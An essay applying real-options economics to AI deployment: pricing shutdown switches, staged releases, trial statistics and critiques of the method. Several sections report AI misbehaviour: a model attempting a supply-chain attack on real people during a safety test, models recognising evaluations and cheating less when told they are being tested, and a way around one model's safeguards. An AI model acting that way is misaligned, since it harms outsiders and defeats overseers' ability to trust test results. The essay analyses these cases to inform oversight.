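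The finding that suspension adds no value beyond the throttle also depends on there being only one kind of bad state. A filter that blocks one dangerous use would do little against a different problem, such as a flaw that affects every answer. Suppose half of bad states are of this second kind, the throttle has no effect on them, and everything else stays the same. The throttle alone would then be worth half as much, about 21.9, and adding suspension would raise the total by about 15.6, to 37.5. A company has more reason to pay for a broad switch when it is unsure what could go wrong.

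The ability to stop also changes the decision to launch. In Kulatilaka's example, a firm with no options invests once the price reaches 0.50. If it can wait, it invests at 0.84, because investing means giving up the chance to learn more. If it can also abandon the project later, it invests at 0.70, and if it can shut down temporarily, at 0.58. A company with a good switch should likewise be willing to launch on weaker evidence. Some of the switch's value then comes from launching systems the company would otherwise have held back, so an error in that value is more dangerous.

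### How much to spend on the switch

Under the rule in Kulatilaka's *The Value of Flexibility* (1986), a firm should buy a flexible production system, one that can change processes, only if the extra value exceeds the extra cost. In the AI example, the operator should spend no more than 31.25 over the three quarters to build and maintain the ability to suspend and restart, and should launch without it if it would cost more. If building it cost nothing, the operator could spend about 10.4 a quarter on maintaining it, or roughly 10 percent of revenue.

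The same rule applies to each part of the switch. Before launch, the right to restart is worth 7.5, so the operator should not pay more than that for, say, spare chips it holds throughout the deployment. But once the operator has suspended the service, the right is worth 30. Paying to reserve chips only during a suspension would be cheaper, if a supplier would agree to that.

Kulatilaka measures the value of flexibility against the best inflexible alternative, which for an AI company may be not launching. If the probability of a bad state were 0.8 instead of 0.25, the deployment would be worth −14 without a switch and 86 with suspension. The difference is 100, but the company could avoid the loss of 14 by not launching, so the switch is worth only 86. The switch's value rises with the probability of a bad state up to about 0.75. Above that, the company wouldn't launch without the switch,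 and the switch's value falls because the deployment is worth less even with it.

Suspension adds about 25 percent to the value of the invented deployment. Industrial examples give smaller gains. Kulatilaka's two-mode factory gained about 15 percent over the better fixed technology. Ajak and Topal (2015), in *Real option in action*, valued the right to move work between the pits of a mine and found gains of 8 to 15 percent, depending on how many flexible options the design included. The AI figure is higher only because the example assumes a bad-state harm of 200. With a harm of 150, suspension would be worth 12.5, less than a tenth of the deployment's value without it. An operator's estimate of rare, severe harm will usually matter more than its estimates of switching costs.

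### When the operator pays for only part of the harm

So far, the operator has counted every dollar of harm. But much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who can't make the operator pay for it, and an operator that maximizes profit will leave that harm out.

Suppose the operator pays for half of the harm. In the bad state, its share is 100 a quarter, which equals its revenue. If it keeps the system running, it breaks even in the second quarter. In the third, it has an even chance of earning 85 after a successful repair or breaking even after a failed one, so continuing is worth 42.5 on average. Suspending costs 20 and gives it an even chance of restarting for a profit of 75, so suspending is worth 17.5. The operator therefore keeps the system running, and the switch is worth nothing to it, although using the switch would save 31.25 on average when all the harm is counted.

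The company uses suspension only if it pays for more than about 58 percent of the harm. At 75 percent, the switch is worth 12.5 to the company, well below its value to society of 31.25. A company that pays for most of the harm can therefore still budget far too little for the switch.

The company would use the targeted throttle if it paid for more than about 35 percent of the harm, a lower threshold than for suspension, because the throttle keeps some of the revenue. If it paid for half, the throttle would be worth 10 to the company and 43.75 when all harm is counted. A regulator with limited power to make companies pay for harm might therefore get more from a good throttle than from a suspension switch that the company has no reason to use.

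Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what society loses when a service stops. Suppose customers gain 80 a quarter beyond what they pay. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the bad branch is worth 45 if the service runs throughout and 50 if the operator suspends it. The ability to suspend has a social value of only 1.25. If the extra benefit exceeded about 83 a quarter, suspending the service would do more damage than running it. A company that paid for all the harm but received none of that benefit would still suspend. If customers' benefits fell in proportion to revenue, the targeted throttle would preserve 40 percent of those benefits and still have a social value of 25.75.

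## What starting small buys: staged deployment as an option to expand

The service in the previous example launched at full scale. Its operator could instead have opened it to a few customers and released it widely only if the results were good. This is staged deployment, in which each larger release depends on the results of the previous one. Like the oil company's right to enlarge its plant, it is an option to expand. The operator pays for the small stage and gives up some income in the meantime, but it can learn from the results before making the larger commitment.

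An invented example, again in millions of dollars, shows what that knowledge can be worth. A company plans a release that customers will use 10 million times, and expects to earn 100 from it. With probability 0.8 the system is safe. With probability 0.2 it has a flaw that causes one serious incident per 100,000 uses, or 100 incidents in all. Each incident costs the company 4, so an unsafe release loses 300. Releasing at once is worth

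0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 20

Suppose a small trial costs 5 and always reveals the flaw. The company then releases the system only if it is safe, and the plan is worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. The trial avoids an expected loss of 60 for a cost of 5, so it adds 55. As with any option, the company gets this gain only if it can still cancel the release.

### Deploy, wait or pilot

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, published in September 2026, Gaurav Tewari models a company deciding when to build AI into its operations. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. Readers can check the mathematics, but these interests could have influenced what he chose to include in the model.

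The model has two dates. The AI that anyone can buy today has quality m₀, which Tewari calls the frontier. At the later date the frontier will be M, which is uncertain and has an average of μ. The company has its own capability, k₀, which includes usable data and trained staff. Using AI of quality m earns the company Ak₀m per period, where A measures how much the work matters. Full deployment costs I, which the company can't recover.

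The company can deploy today and earn money in both periods. But it will have built its software and procedures around today's AI, so it captures only a share ρ of any later improvement. Tewari calls ρ modularity. Alternatively, the company can wait, see how good AI becomes, and deploy later if that is profitable. Or it can pay p for a pilot, which earns nothing but raises its capability by ℓ, and then make the same decision later. The three choices are worth:

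Deploy: D = Ak₀m₀ − I + δA(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

Wait: W = δE[max(Ak₀M − I, 0)]

Pilot: P = −p + δE[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

δ discounts later income, d is the capability the company gains from full deployment, and E is the average over the possible values of M. The formulas for waiting and piloting, unlike the one for deploying, contain the option payoff max(V − I, 0).

In an invented example, Ak₀ is 1, the cost is 100 and today's frontier is 50. The future frontier will be 60 or 180 with equal odds, ρ is 0.2, and there is no discounting and no learning from full deployment. Deploying now earns 50 today and an average of 64 later, which is 50 plus a fifth of the expected improvement of 70, so it is worth 50 + 64 − 100 = 14. A company that waits deploys only if the frontier reaches 180, which gives it a half chance of gaining 80, so waiting is worth 40. A pilot that costs 5 and raises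 capability by 10 percent increases that gain to 98, so starting with the pilot is worth 49 − 5 = 44.

| Future frontier | Modularity ρ | Deploy now | Wait | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 180 | 0.2 | 14 | 40 | 44 |
| 20 or 220 | 0.2 | 14 | 60 | 66 |
| 70 or 190 | 0.2 | 16 | 45 | 49.5 |
| 60 or 180 | 1 | 70 | 40 | 44 |

Widening the outcomes to 20 and 220 leaves the average unchanged, so the value of deploying stays the same. But waiting and piloting become worth more, as options do when uncertainty rises.

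Raising both outcomes by 10 adds 2 to the value of deploying at once and 5.5 to the value of the pilot. The better a company expects AI to become, the more reason it may have to put off full deployment, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. The paradox depends on low modularity. At ρ = 1, the deployed system captures every improvement, and deploying at once is worth 70.

In this case, deploying becomes better than the pilot when ρ passes 44/70, or about 0.629. With the wider outcomes, the threshold is 66/70, or about 0.943. Faster expected progress can lower or raise the threshold. Adding 30 to both of the original outcomes lowers it from 0.629 to 0.605, but adding 60 raises it to 0.715, because the company would then deploy in both cases and benefit from the pilot's added skill in each. Tewari finds a similar U-shape in his own numerical examples but doesn't claim that it is general.

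The model also gives a spending limit for the pilot. With outcomes of 60 or 180, the added capability is worth 9, so a pilot that cost 10 would be worse than waiting. With outcomes of 20 or 220, it is worth 11, so the same pilot would be better. In either case, the same 10 percent gain in capability would be worth only 6.4 if it came from full deployment, because the company would be applying it to an older system. Tewari proves that a pilot beats both alternatives if the company learns enough from it and the frontier never gets worse. Competition favors deploying at once, which would be as good as the pilot if delay cost the company 30 in lost customers.

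Tewari's model addresses a different problem from that of an operator that wants to know whether its system is safe. The company in the model sees M whether it pilots or waits, so piloting gives it skill but no extra information. Tewari assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn, and acknowledges that a real pilot may also reveal whether a use of AI is viable. More importantly, the earnings Akm are never negative, so the worst outcome for a deployed system in the model is that it becomes outdated.

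The pilot also can't lose more than its cost, p, but a trial of a dangerous system can. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test it was undergoing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An operator therefore has to include harm to outsiders in the cost of even a small stage, and may need to restrict what the system can reach as well as how many people use it.

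### Small patches and large pivots

A company keeps making release decisions after its first launch. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can either patch its product or pivot. A patch, such as a small retraining or a price change, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a move to a new base model, costs more and is harder to undo.

The company privately observes a number z, its technical standing or reputation, which moves randomly. As with the copper mine, the best policy is to do nothing over a range of conditions. When z falls to a lower trigger, β₁, the company pays K₁ for a patch and z jumps to a target, z₁*. When z rises to an upper trigger, β₂, the company pays K₂ for a pivot and z jumps to another target, z₂*. Both targets lie between the triggers. If V is the value of the company, the triggers and targets satisfy

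V(βᵢ) = V(zᵢ*) − Kᵢ, V′(βᵢ) = 0, V′(zᵢ*) = 0

where i is 1 for the patch and 2 for the pivot. The first equation means that, at a trigger, acting and waiting are equally good. The slope is zero at each target because the company chooses the best place to land. It is zero at each trigger because the value of jumping doesn't depend on where z starts. In simple cases, higher costs move the triggers apart and make the jumps larger, much as switching costs widen the gap between closing and reopening a mine.

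The company also chooses how often to publish evidence about z, such as benchmark results and safety reports. Customers adopt the product once their estimate of z reaches a cutoff. Close to the cutoff, a bad result could push the estimate back and delay adoption, while a good one could speed it up only slightly, so the company has a reason to publish nothing for a while. In Buhai's model, the company announces short quiet periods near the cutoff and near both triggers. The result is a cycle of waiting, patching, waiting again and pivoting, in which the company publishes less evidence before each major release and a burst of it when the release comes out.

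Buhai proves that exactly one set of triggers and targets satisfies these conditions, and that following it is optimal for the company. The uniqueness proof covers strategies that depend only on the current state, and Buhai assumes the quiet period near the customers' cutoff rather than deriving it. His conditions also imply that, at either trigger, a patch and a pivot leave the company equally well off after costs. In the model, the company therefore has a reason to act at the triggers but no reason to pivot rather than patch.

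Whether AI companies behave this way is untested. Buhai predicts that, just before a major release, they publish fewer results and the results vary less. He also predicts that measured performance clusters around two levels, one after patches and one after pivots. He expects patches to bunch up after major releases rather than before them, and a company's debts to have no effect on the timing of easily reversed patches. He specifies what would count against each prediction; for example, steady or rising publication before major releases would refute the first. A drop in publication would only weakly support the model, since engineers busy finishing a release also have less time to write reports.

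If the prediction about silence is right, outsiders such as regulators and customers get the least new evidence just before the largest step, even if the company has learned a great deal from a small stage. Buhai suggests permitting quiet periods that are short, limited in total and announced in advance.

### How much a clean trial proves

In the opening example, the trial always revealed the flaw, but a real trial reveals a rare flaw only if something goes wrong while it is running.

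Suppose each use causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean trial, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate, p, is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean uses, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 3,000 incidents in a release of 10 million uses. The true number may be zero, but the company can't tell from the trial. To lower the bound to one incident in 10 million uses, the company would need 30 million clean uses, three times as many as in the release.

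A trial can still be worth running if it has some chance of revealing the flaw. In the opening example, an unsafe system causes one incident per 100,000 uses, so a trial of 10,000 uses has a 9.5 percent chance of producing one. Starting with that trial is worth 20.7, compared with 20 for releasing at once. A trial of 100,000 uses would reveal the flaw 63 percent of the time and, if it still cost 5, would raise the value to about 53.

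Small trials do even worse when the company starts out more doubtful. If the chance of a flaw were 30 percent, releasing at once would be worth −20, so the company would hold the system back. A clean trial of 10,000 uses wouldn't change that decision, because the release would still lose money on average. The trial would be worth nothing and cost 5. A trial would need about 33,000 uses to pay for itself.

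Anthropic's search of its own records suggests how rare serious incidents can be. The company already knew of four cases in which Claude models had access to the real internet during cybersecurity tests after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic reports that a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which found those four incidents and no others as severe. At a rate of 4 in 9.2 million, a sample of 10,000 transcripts would have about a 0.4 percent chance of containing one.

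But the formula assumes that incidents are independent, and these were not. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A trial with that fault might have produced several incidents in a week, while one without it might have run for years with none. The same problem arises when early users differ from later ones, since a trial with carefully chosen customers reveals little about what criminals would do with the system.

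The operator can learn more from a small trial by looking for near misses as well as harm. Suppose the unsafe system in the example has 100 near misses for every incident, which works out to one near miss per 1,000 uses. A trial of 10,000 uses would then produce about ten near misses, and an operator who was checking for them would almost certainly discover the flaw. For rare harms, better monitoring can therefore be worth more than a larger trial. The operator could also invite experts to attack the system, which tests rare cases without waiting for them to occur.

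The evidence also applies only to the version the operator tested. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had released versions 5.1 and 5.2 by November. Such frequent releases complicate Tewari's case for modularity. A modular deployment gains more from new models because it can adopt them cheaply, but each replacement makes the old model's clean record less relevant.

### When the model suspects a test

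The 3/n bound also assumes the system behaves the same way in the trial as afterward. An AI model that can recognize a test may behave differently during it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines evaluation awareness as models recognizing that they are being evaluated and changing their behavior as a result.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure doesn't show how often the model acted differently as a result.

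Some evidence suggests that behavior does change. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

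If a trial had the same effect on a model as that sentence, harm would be about a fifth as common in the trial as in full service. The upper bound after 10,000 clean uses would then rise from 3,000 to roughly 15,000 incidents in 10 million uses. If the model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, a clean trial would provide no evidence, however long it ran.

In Anthropic's own tests, reviewers also used tools that read a model's internal activity, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. An operator can't correct the results of a trial without knowing this.

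A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers still recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

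XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they were aware of being tested. If training made the models safer, good results are a reason to exercise the option to expand and release them more widely, but if the models recognized the test, the results show little about a wider release.

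This problem strengthens the case for staged deployment over laboratory testing. A real customer's request looks the same to the model whether the service has a hundred users or a million, so a small release gives it fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial test does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, and similarly concludes that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. But a small release has this advantage only if customers use the system for their ordinary work. If they mostly probe it for weaknesses, the model may again conclude that it is in a test.

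### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show what companies hope to gain from staged deployment. On April 7, the company published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through a program called Project Glasswing. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the goal was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had models with similar abilities.

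Glasswing's main purpose was therefore to reduce the harm that such models could do. In this respect it resembles Tewari's pilot, which builds skill instead of revealing facts. If defenders repair their software during the restricted stage, a later public release is less dangerous, even if Anthropic learns nothing new about the model. Anthropic could also learn from the partners how useful the model was for defense, but not how the public would misuse it, because it had chosen the partners for their trustworthiness.

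The company used a different model to learn about misuse. On April 16 it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests. Opus 4.7 was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, partly because Anthropic had tried to limit those skills during training. The company said the safeguards' performance in real use would help it prepare a broad release of Mythos-class models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) also describes this plan.

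Testing the safeguards on a weaker model limits the damage if they fail, and ordinary customers' use can show how often the filters block harmless work. But attackers have less reason to look for a way around the filters when the model is less useful to them, so the most important weakness could go undiscovered until the stronger model comes out. Later events are consistent with this. In June, after nearly eight weeks of experience with Opus 4.7, Anthropic still had to train a new classifier to block a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards.

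On June 9, Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, the broad release, had safeguards against high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it three days later. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was offered to a small number of trusted partners. This let Anthropic expand access to most of the model's abilities while keeping the most dangerous ones at the earlier stage, limited to those partners.

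Anthropic released a public version of Mythos only about two months after considering the model too dangerous for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasizes how quickly the company had moved on from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient. The Opus 4.7 stage may have given it good reason for confidence, but Fortune notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for a public share offering. A company expands when it expects to profit, and both better evidence and a greater need for revenue raise that expectation. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more. They could judge better if the company announced before each stage what results would lead it to expand, hold or withdraw, as Tewari recommends for pilots.

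Companies can also skip a stage. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI did test Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, and the company is extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic has widened the restricted stage for the version without the safeguards but has not yet used its option to release that version to everyone.

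## The case against pricing: why a shutdown provision may not be a calculable option

The operator in the worked example knew the chance of a bad state, the harm it would cause and the cost of stopping. No real operator knows these things about an AI system, and critics of real options have long argued that the method fails when such quantities are unknown. Some doubt that projects of this kind contain an option at all, while others accept that they do but doubt that anyone can calculate its value.

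### Does a deployment contain an option?

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object to calling every staged investment a real option. Spreading the cost over several payments limits a company's losses only if the company can stop when the results are bad.

The holder of a financial option can easily tell when to give up on it. The holder can't change the value of the share, can see that value in the market every day, and must decide by a set expiry date. A company developing a new technology has none of these advantages. Its own work changes the project's prospects, so after a failed test the team can always argue that another month, another design or another group of customers would bring success, and nobody can prove them wrong. Adner and Levinthal mention a drug company that starts a research project on Monday, and ask whether it makes a conscious choice on Tuesday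 to continue.

Their argument suggests three questions about an AI deployment: whether the operator has a real right to stop, whether stopping limits its losses, and whether it will ever face a definite decision.

An operator that serves the model from its own computers usually has the right to suspend it. But Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017) point out in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management* that earlier contracts can oblige a firm to act. For example, an AI company that has guaranteed a hospital uninterrupted service has given up part of its right to suspend the model.

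Suspending an AI system limits the operator's losses only in part, whereas the buyer of a financial option can't lose more than its price. The operator avoids later harm but can't recall malicious code the system has already spread or private data it has already leaked.

The requirement for a definite decision is the hardest to meet. An AI operator learns about its system gradually from its own tests, patches and monitoring, and the next patch might always fix the problem. Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set deadlines, milestones and permitted courses of action at the start. They admit that a team that has to stop on schedule may discard something valuable it found along the way.

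McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that this definition is too narrow. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the firm better access to them than others have. They also count changing a project's scale as flexibility, which would include throttling. They object to rigid criteria because a firm writes them based on what it knows at the start and will know more later. Zardkoohi (2004) likewise argues in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?* that the best use of an option requires flexible timing. Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

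The trade-off is milder for suspension than for the research projects Adner and Levinthal had in mind. A company that abandons a drug too early may lose the drug, but an operator that suspends a service too early can restart it. In the worked example, a false alarm cost 100, a large loss, but the operator still had a profitable service afterward. An AI operator can therefore set stricter criteria for suspension than for permanent shutdown. If criteria and review dates are written down before launch, and the people in charge would follow them, a hosted deployment comes close to meeting Adner and Levinthal's conditions. Without written criteria and dates, the ability to turn the system off is only a possibility, and an analyst who prices it as an option will overstate its value.

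### No market price for the risk

Trigeorgis could adjust the value of his oil project for risk because oil has a market price. The adjustment relies on replication, in which an analyst finds a set of traded assets that pays the same as the project in every case. The price of those assets is the project's value, whatever anyone believes about the odds.

No traded asset rises and falls with the harm that an AI system causes. When there is no exact match, Trigeorgis suggests using a portfolio that moves closely with the project. Shares in AI companies are a poor candidate because they also respond to demand, interest rates and competition, and an accident at one company could raise another's share price by sending it customers. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, raises this objection to valuing a single textile mill from the shares of other mills, since their success might hurt it.

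*Fisher Separation Theorem* (2022) explains that when markets don't cover a risk, no project has a unique value independent of the investor's beliefs and preferences. In the worked example, the right to suspend is worth 125 times the weight that the operator gives to the bad state. If the weight equals the estimated probability of 0.25, the switch is worth 31.25. An operator that especially fears the bad state might use a weight of 0.35 and value the same switch at 43.75. Trigeorgis similarly gave the good oil price less weight than its true odds, but oil trading determines the weight for an oil project. Each operator has to choose its own weight for AI harm because no market covers that risk.

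Borison shows how far such choices can move an answer. In his example, a company can buy and develop a natural gas field now for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years. He values that right in five ways:

| Method | Value of the right to wait, $ million | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, using a gas company's shares | 19 | Do neither |
| The same formula with managers' estimates | 71 | Buy the right |
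| Managers' cash-flow forecast, treated as if it were a market price | 113 | Buy the field now |
| Decision tree with managers' probabilities | 280, after subtracting its cost | Buy the field now |
| Market prices for gas, managers' probabilities for the size of the field | 125 | Buy the right |

The table makes the methods look more contradictory than they are, because Borison also changed the inputs. The replication assumes that the field holds 100 billion cubic feet of gas, while the last three methods assume an average of 145 billion. Smith and Nau show in *Valuing Risky Projects* that option pricing and decision analysis must agree when analysts apply both correctly. But an AI operator would have at least as much freedom to choose its inputs as Borison had, and nobody could check them against a market.

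Decision trees and simulation both replace a market price with someone's judgment. A decision tree, like the one behind the three-quarter AI example, doesn't need a traded asset, because the analyst supplies the probabilities. Trigeorgis objects that the usual tree applies one discount rate throughout, even though a project's risk changes as it goes on. Simulation can handle more sources of uncertainty by generating thousands of possible futures. *Evaluating the Impact of Intelligent Data Processing for Corporate Finance* (Kabaivanov and Markovska, 2026) uses it to value companies' adoption of AI tools, and describes options to expand a tool's use, scale it down, put it on hold or end it. Trigeorgis warns that simulation results are questionable unless the analyst knows how the uncertain quantities move together.

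Borison prefers the mixed method in the last row, which Smith and Nau developed. It takes market prices for the risks that have them and uses managers' probabilities for the rest. An AI operator could use market prices for electricity costs, for example. But most of the value of a safety switch comes from the harm it avoids, so the valuation would still depend mostly on judgment.

The defenders' best reply is that ordinary budgeting has the same weakness. *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* argues that the method is justified whenever investors want managers to maximize net present value. A company that won't price its switch because it can't measure harm still has to decide whether to launch, and its forecast for that decision also includes a guess about harm, often an implicit zero. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't make the result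 a market price. The figure of 31.25 is what the operator's own beliefs imply about the switch.

### Bad news that arrives all at once

The mine model leaves out sudden jumps. An AI operator that waits for harm to reach a threshold may see no harm for a year and then a disaster.

In the bad state of the worked example, the system causes 200 of harm in the second quarter, and the operator can avoid all of it by suspending at the start. If 25 percent of that harm instead happens on the first day, before anyone can react, the switch's value falls from 31.25 to 18.75. If more than about 42 percent happens on the first day, suspending prevents too little harm to be worthwhile, and the operator does better to keep the service running for the rest of the quarter. The switch is then worth 10, all of it from the chance to prevent a repeat in the third quarter.

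The switch is worth nothing if there is no repeat of the harm to prevent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve system, model groups of AI agents that act in financial markets and elsewhere. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they prove that every policy of monitoring and intervention leaves the same probability of disaster when the event is irreversible. Only measures taken beforehand, such as removing the agents' ability to take the dangerous action, lower that probability.

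The proof assumes that controls on a running system can't influence when the irreversible act occurs, so it assumes much of its conclusion. An operator can influence that timing by suspending the system on an early, weak warning, because a system that is off can't act. But the result fairly describes a switch used only after harm is visible, and it is a good argument for spending some of the switch's budget on prevention.

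Jumps don't make an option impossible to price. In *Practical guide to real options in discrete time*, Boyarchenko and Levendorskii derive exact rules for when to act, even if conditions can jump and extreme moves are common. The best policy is still to act once conditions cross a threshold, although they may be well past it by the time the firm acts. A firm should make an irreversible investment once the project would be worth its cost even if each future payoff reflected the worst conditions reached between now and the date of that payoff. A developer could apply this rule to publishing a model's weights, which it can't undo.

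An operator can also respond to the risk of a jump before it happens. In the two-mode model, h is the harm the operator expects in a year, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $50 billion adds $50 million to h even in a year when nothing goes wrong. If near misses convince the operator that the chance is 1 in 100, h rises by another $450 million and may cross the threshold before any accident. But this approach depends on estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

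### One guessed probability

Adner and Levinthal use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. They write that real options suit risk, but that true uncertainty makes it hard to supply even the averages and variances the formulas require. When the possible loss is very large, the option's calculated value can depend almost entirely on one of those numbers.

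Suppose the system in the worked example could also cause a disaster costing 100,000, or $100 billion. Let q be the chance that a deployment without a switch ends this way. If the disaster can happen only while the system runs in the bad state, suspending at the start of the second quarter prevents it, and the switch gains 100,000q in value. If the disaster happens in the first quarter, before any warning, the switch doesn't help. The figures, in millions, are again invented:

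| Chance of disaster, q | Value of the switch if it prevents the disaster | Value of the switch if the disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32.25 | 31.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41.25 | 31.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 131.25 | 31.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 157.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the company wouldn't launch without a switch. A switch that prevents the disaster makes launching worthwhile, so it is worth the deployment's whole value of 157.5. A switch that comes too late is worth nothing, because the company shouldn't launch even with it.

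Experience would hardly help the operator choose a row. By the rule for clean trials, the operator would need about 3,000 comparable deployments without a disaster to be fairly sure that the chance was below 1 in 1,000. Expert judgment isn't much more reliable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies should develop frontier AI, using risk figures from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the group's example, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 percent if development runs at full speed. One slower policy in Gan's model lowers it to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan stresses that these results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, and that the risk figures are judgments.

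One response is to limit the risk without pricing it. The AI Futures Project has suggested that outside assessors hold each company to a maximum existential risk, for example 1 percent a month, which would still add up to about 11 percent over a year. Gan studies a similar ceiling and reports the lost services and the remaining risk without converting one into the other. A company can also use a ceiling to decide when to slow down, which it can't do with a price alone. But the assessors would have to estimate the same unknown probability that pricing requires.

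The operator can also work backward from the cost of the switch. Suppose the switch costs 60. Protection against ordinary bad states is worth 31.25, so protection against the disaster must be worth at least 28.75, which it is if q is above about 1 in 3,500. Managers who disagree about whether q is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 can still agree to buy the switch. They must also agree that the switch would act in time, and the method fails if their estimates of q fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. Even so, this is much less demanding than agreeing on a single value for q.

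### When customers can't do without the service

Closing a mine harms few people beyond its owner and workers, but suspending an AI service might stop a hospital from sorting its emergency patients. The operator would then have to choose between the serious harm of suspending the system and the danger of leaving it running.

Leaving a supplier is hard even with plenty of notice. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) lists what an essential public service may have to do to leave a cloud provider: rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace the services that check identities and monitor performance, redo any custom model training and retrain its staff. This work cannot all be done on the day of an emergency suspension. A government can keep full legal authority over such a service and still have no practical way to change providers without interrupting it.

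Dependence also grows as more customers rely on the service, so a value calculated at launch goes out of date. Suppose that each suspended quarter does 20 of harm to customers in the first year, and that this harm rises by 20 every year. If the worked example otherwise repeats each year, the right to suspend is worth 23.75 in the first year, 16.25 in the second, 8.75 in the third and 1.25 in the fourth. From the fifth year it is worth nothing, because stopping the system does more damage than the fault, even though the switch still works and the company may still be paying to maintain it.

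Many customers may also depend on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model creates a risk that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows, because one fault affects all of them. Suspending the model creates the same kind of risk. For example, hospitals that would normally send patients to one another could all lose their systems in the same hour.

This objection is a strong argument against pricing a switch once and relying on the figure, but it doesn't defeat the method. The model can include harm during a suspension as part of the cost of staying off, and the calculation then shows how much reducing that harm is worth. In the fourth year, a fallback that cut the harm of a suspended quarter from 80 to 20 would raise the switch's value from 1.25 to 23.75, so the operator could pay up to 22.5 for it. Targeted throttling would also reduce the harm, because it can spare the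 hospitals. However, the operator has to pay for fallbacks early, while few customers need them, and customers who can leave easily are less profitable to keep.

### Option value without a number

Some writers use the idea of option value without calculating it. In a review of 72 works on national control over AI, Tran uses "retained option value" to mean the practical alternatives that remain after a government or institution has committed to a technology. An alternative counts only if it is technically feasible, the contracts allow it, and the organization that would have to use it is able to do so. Tran adds a second condition, that evidence of a mistake can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

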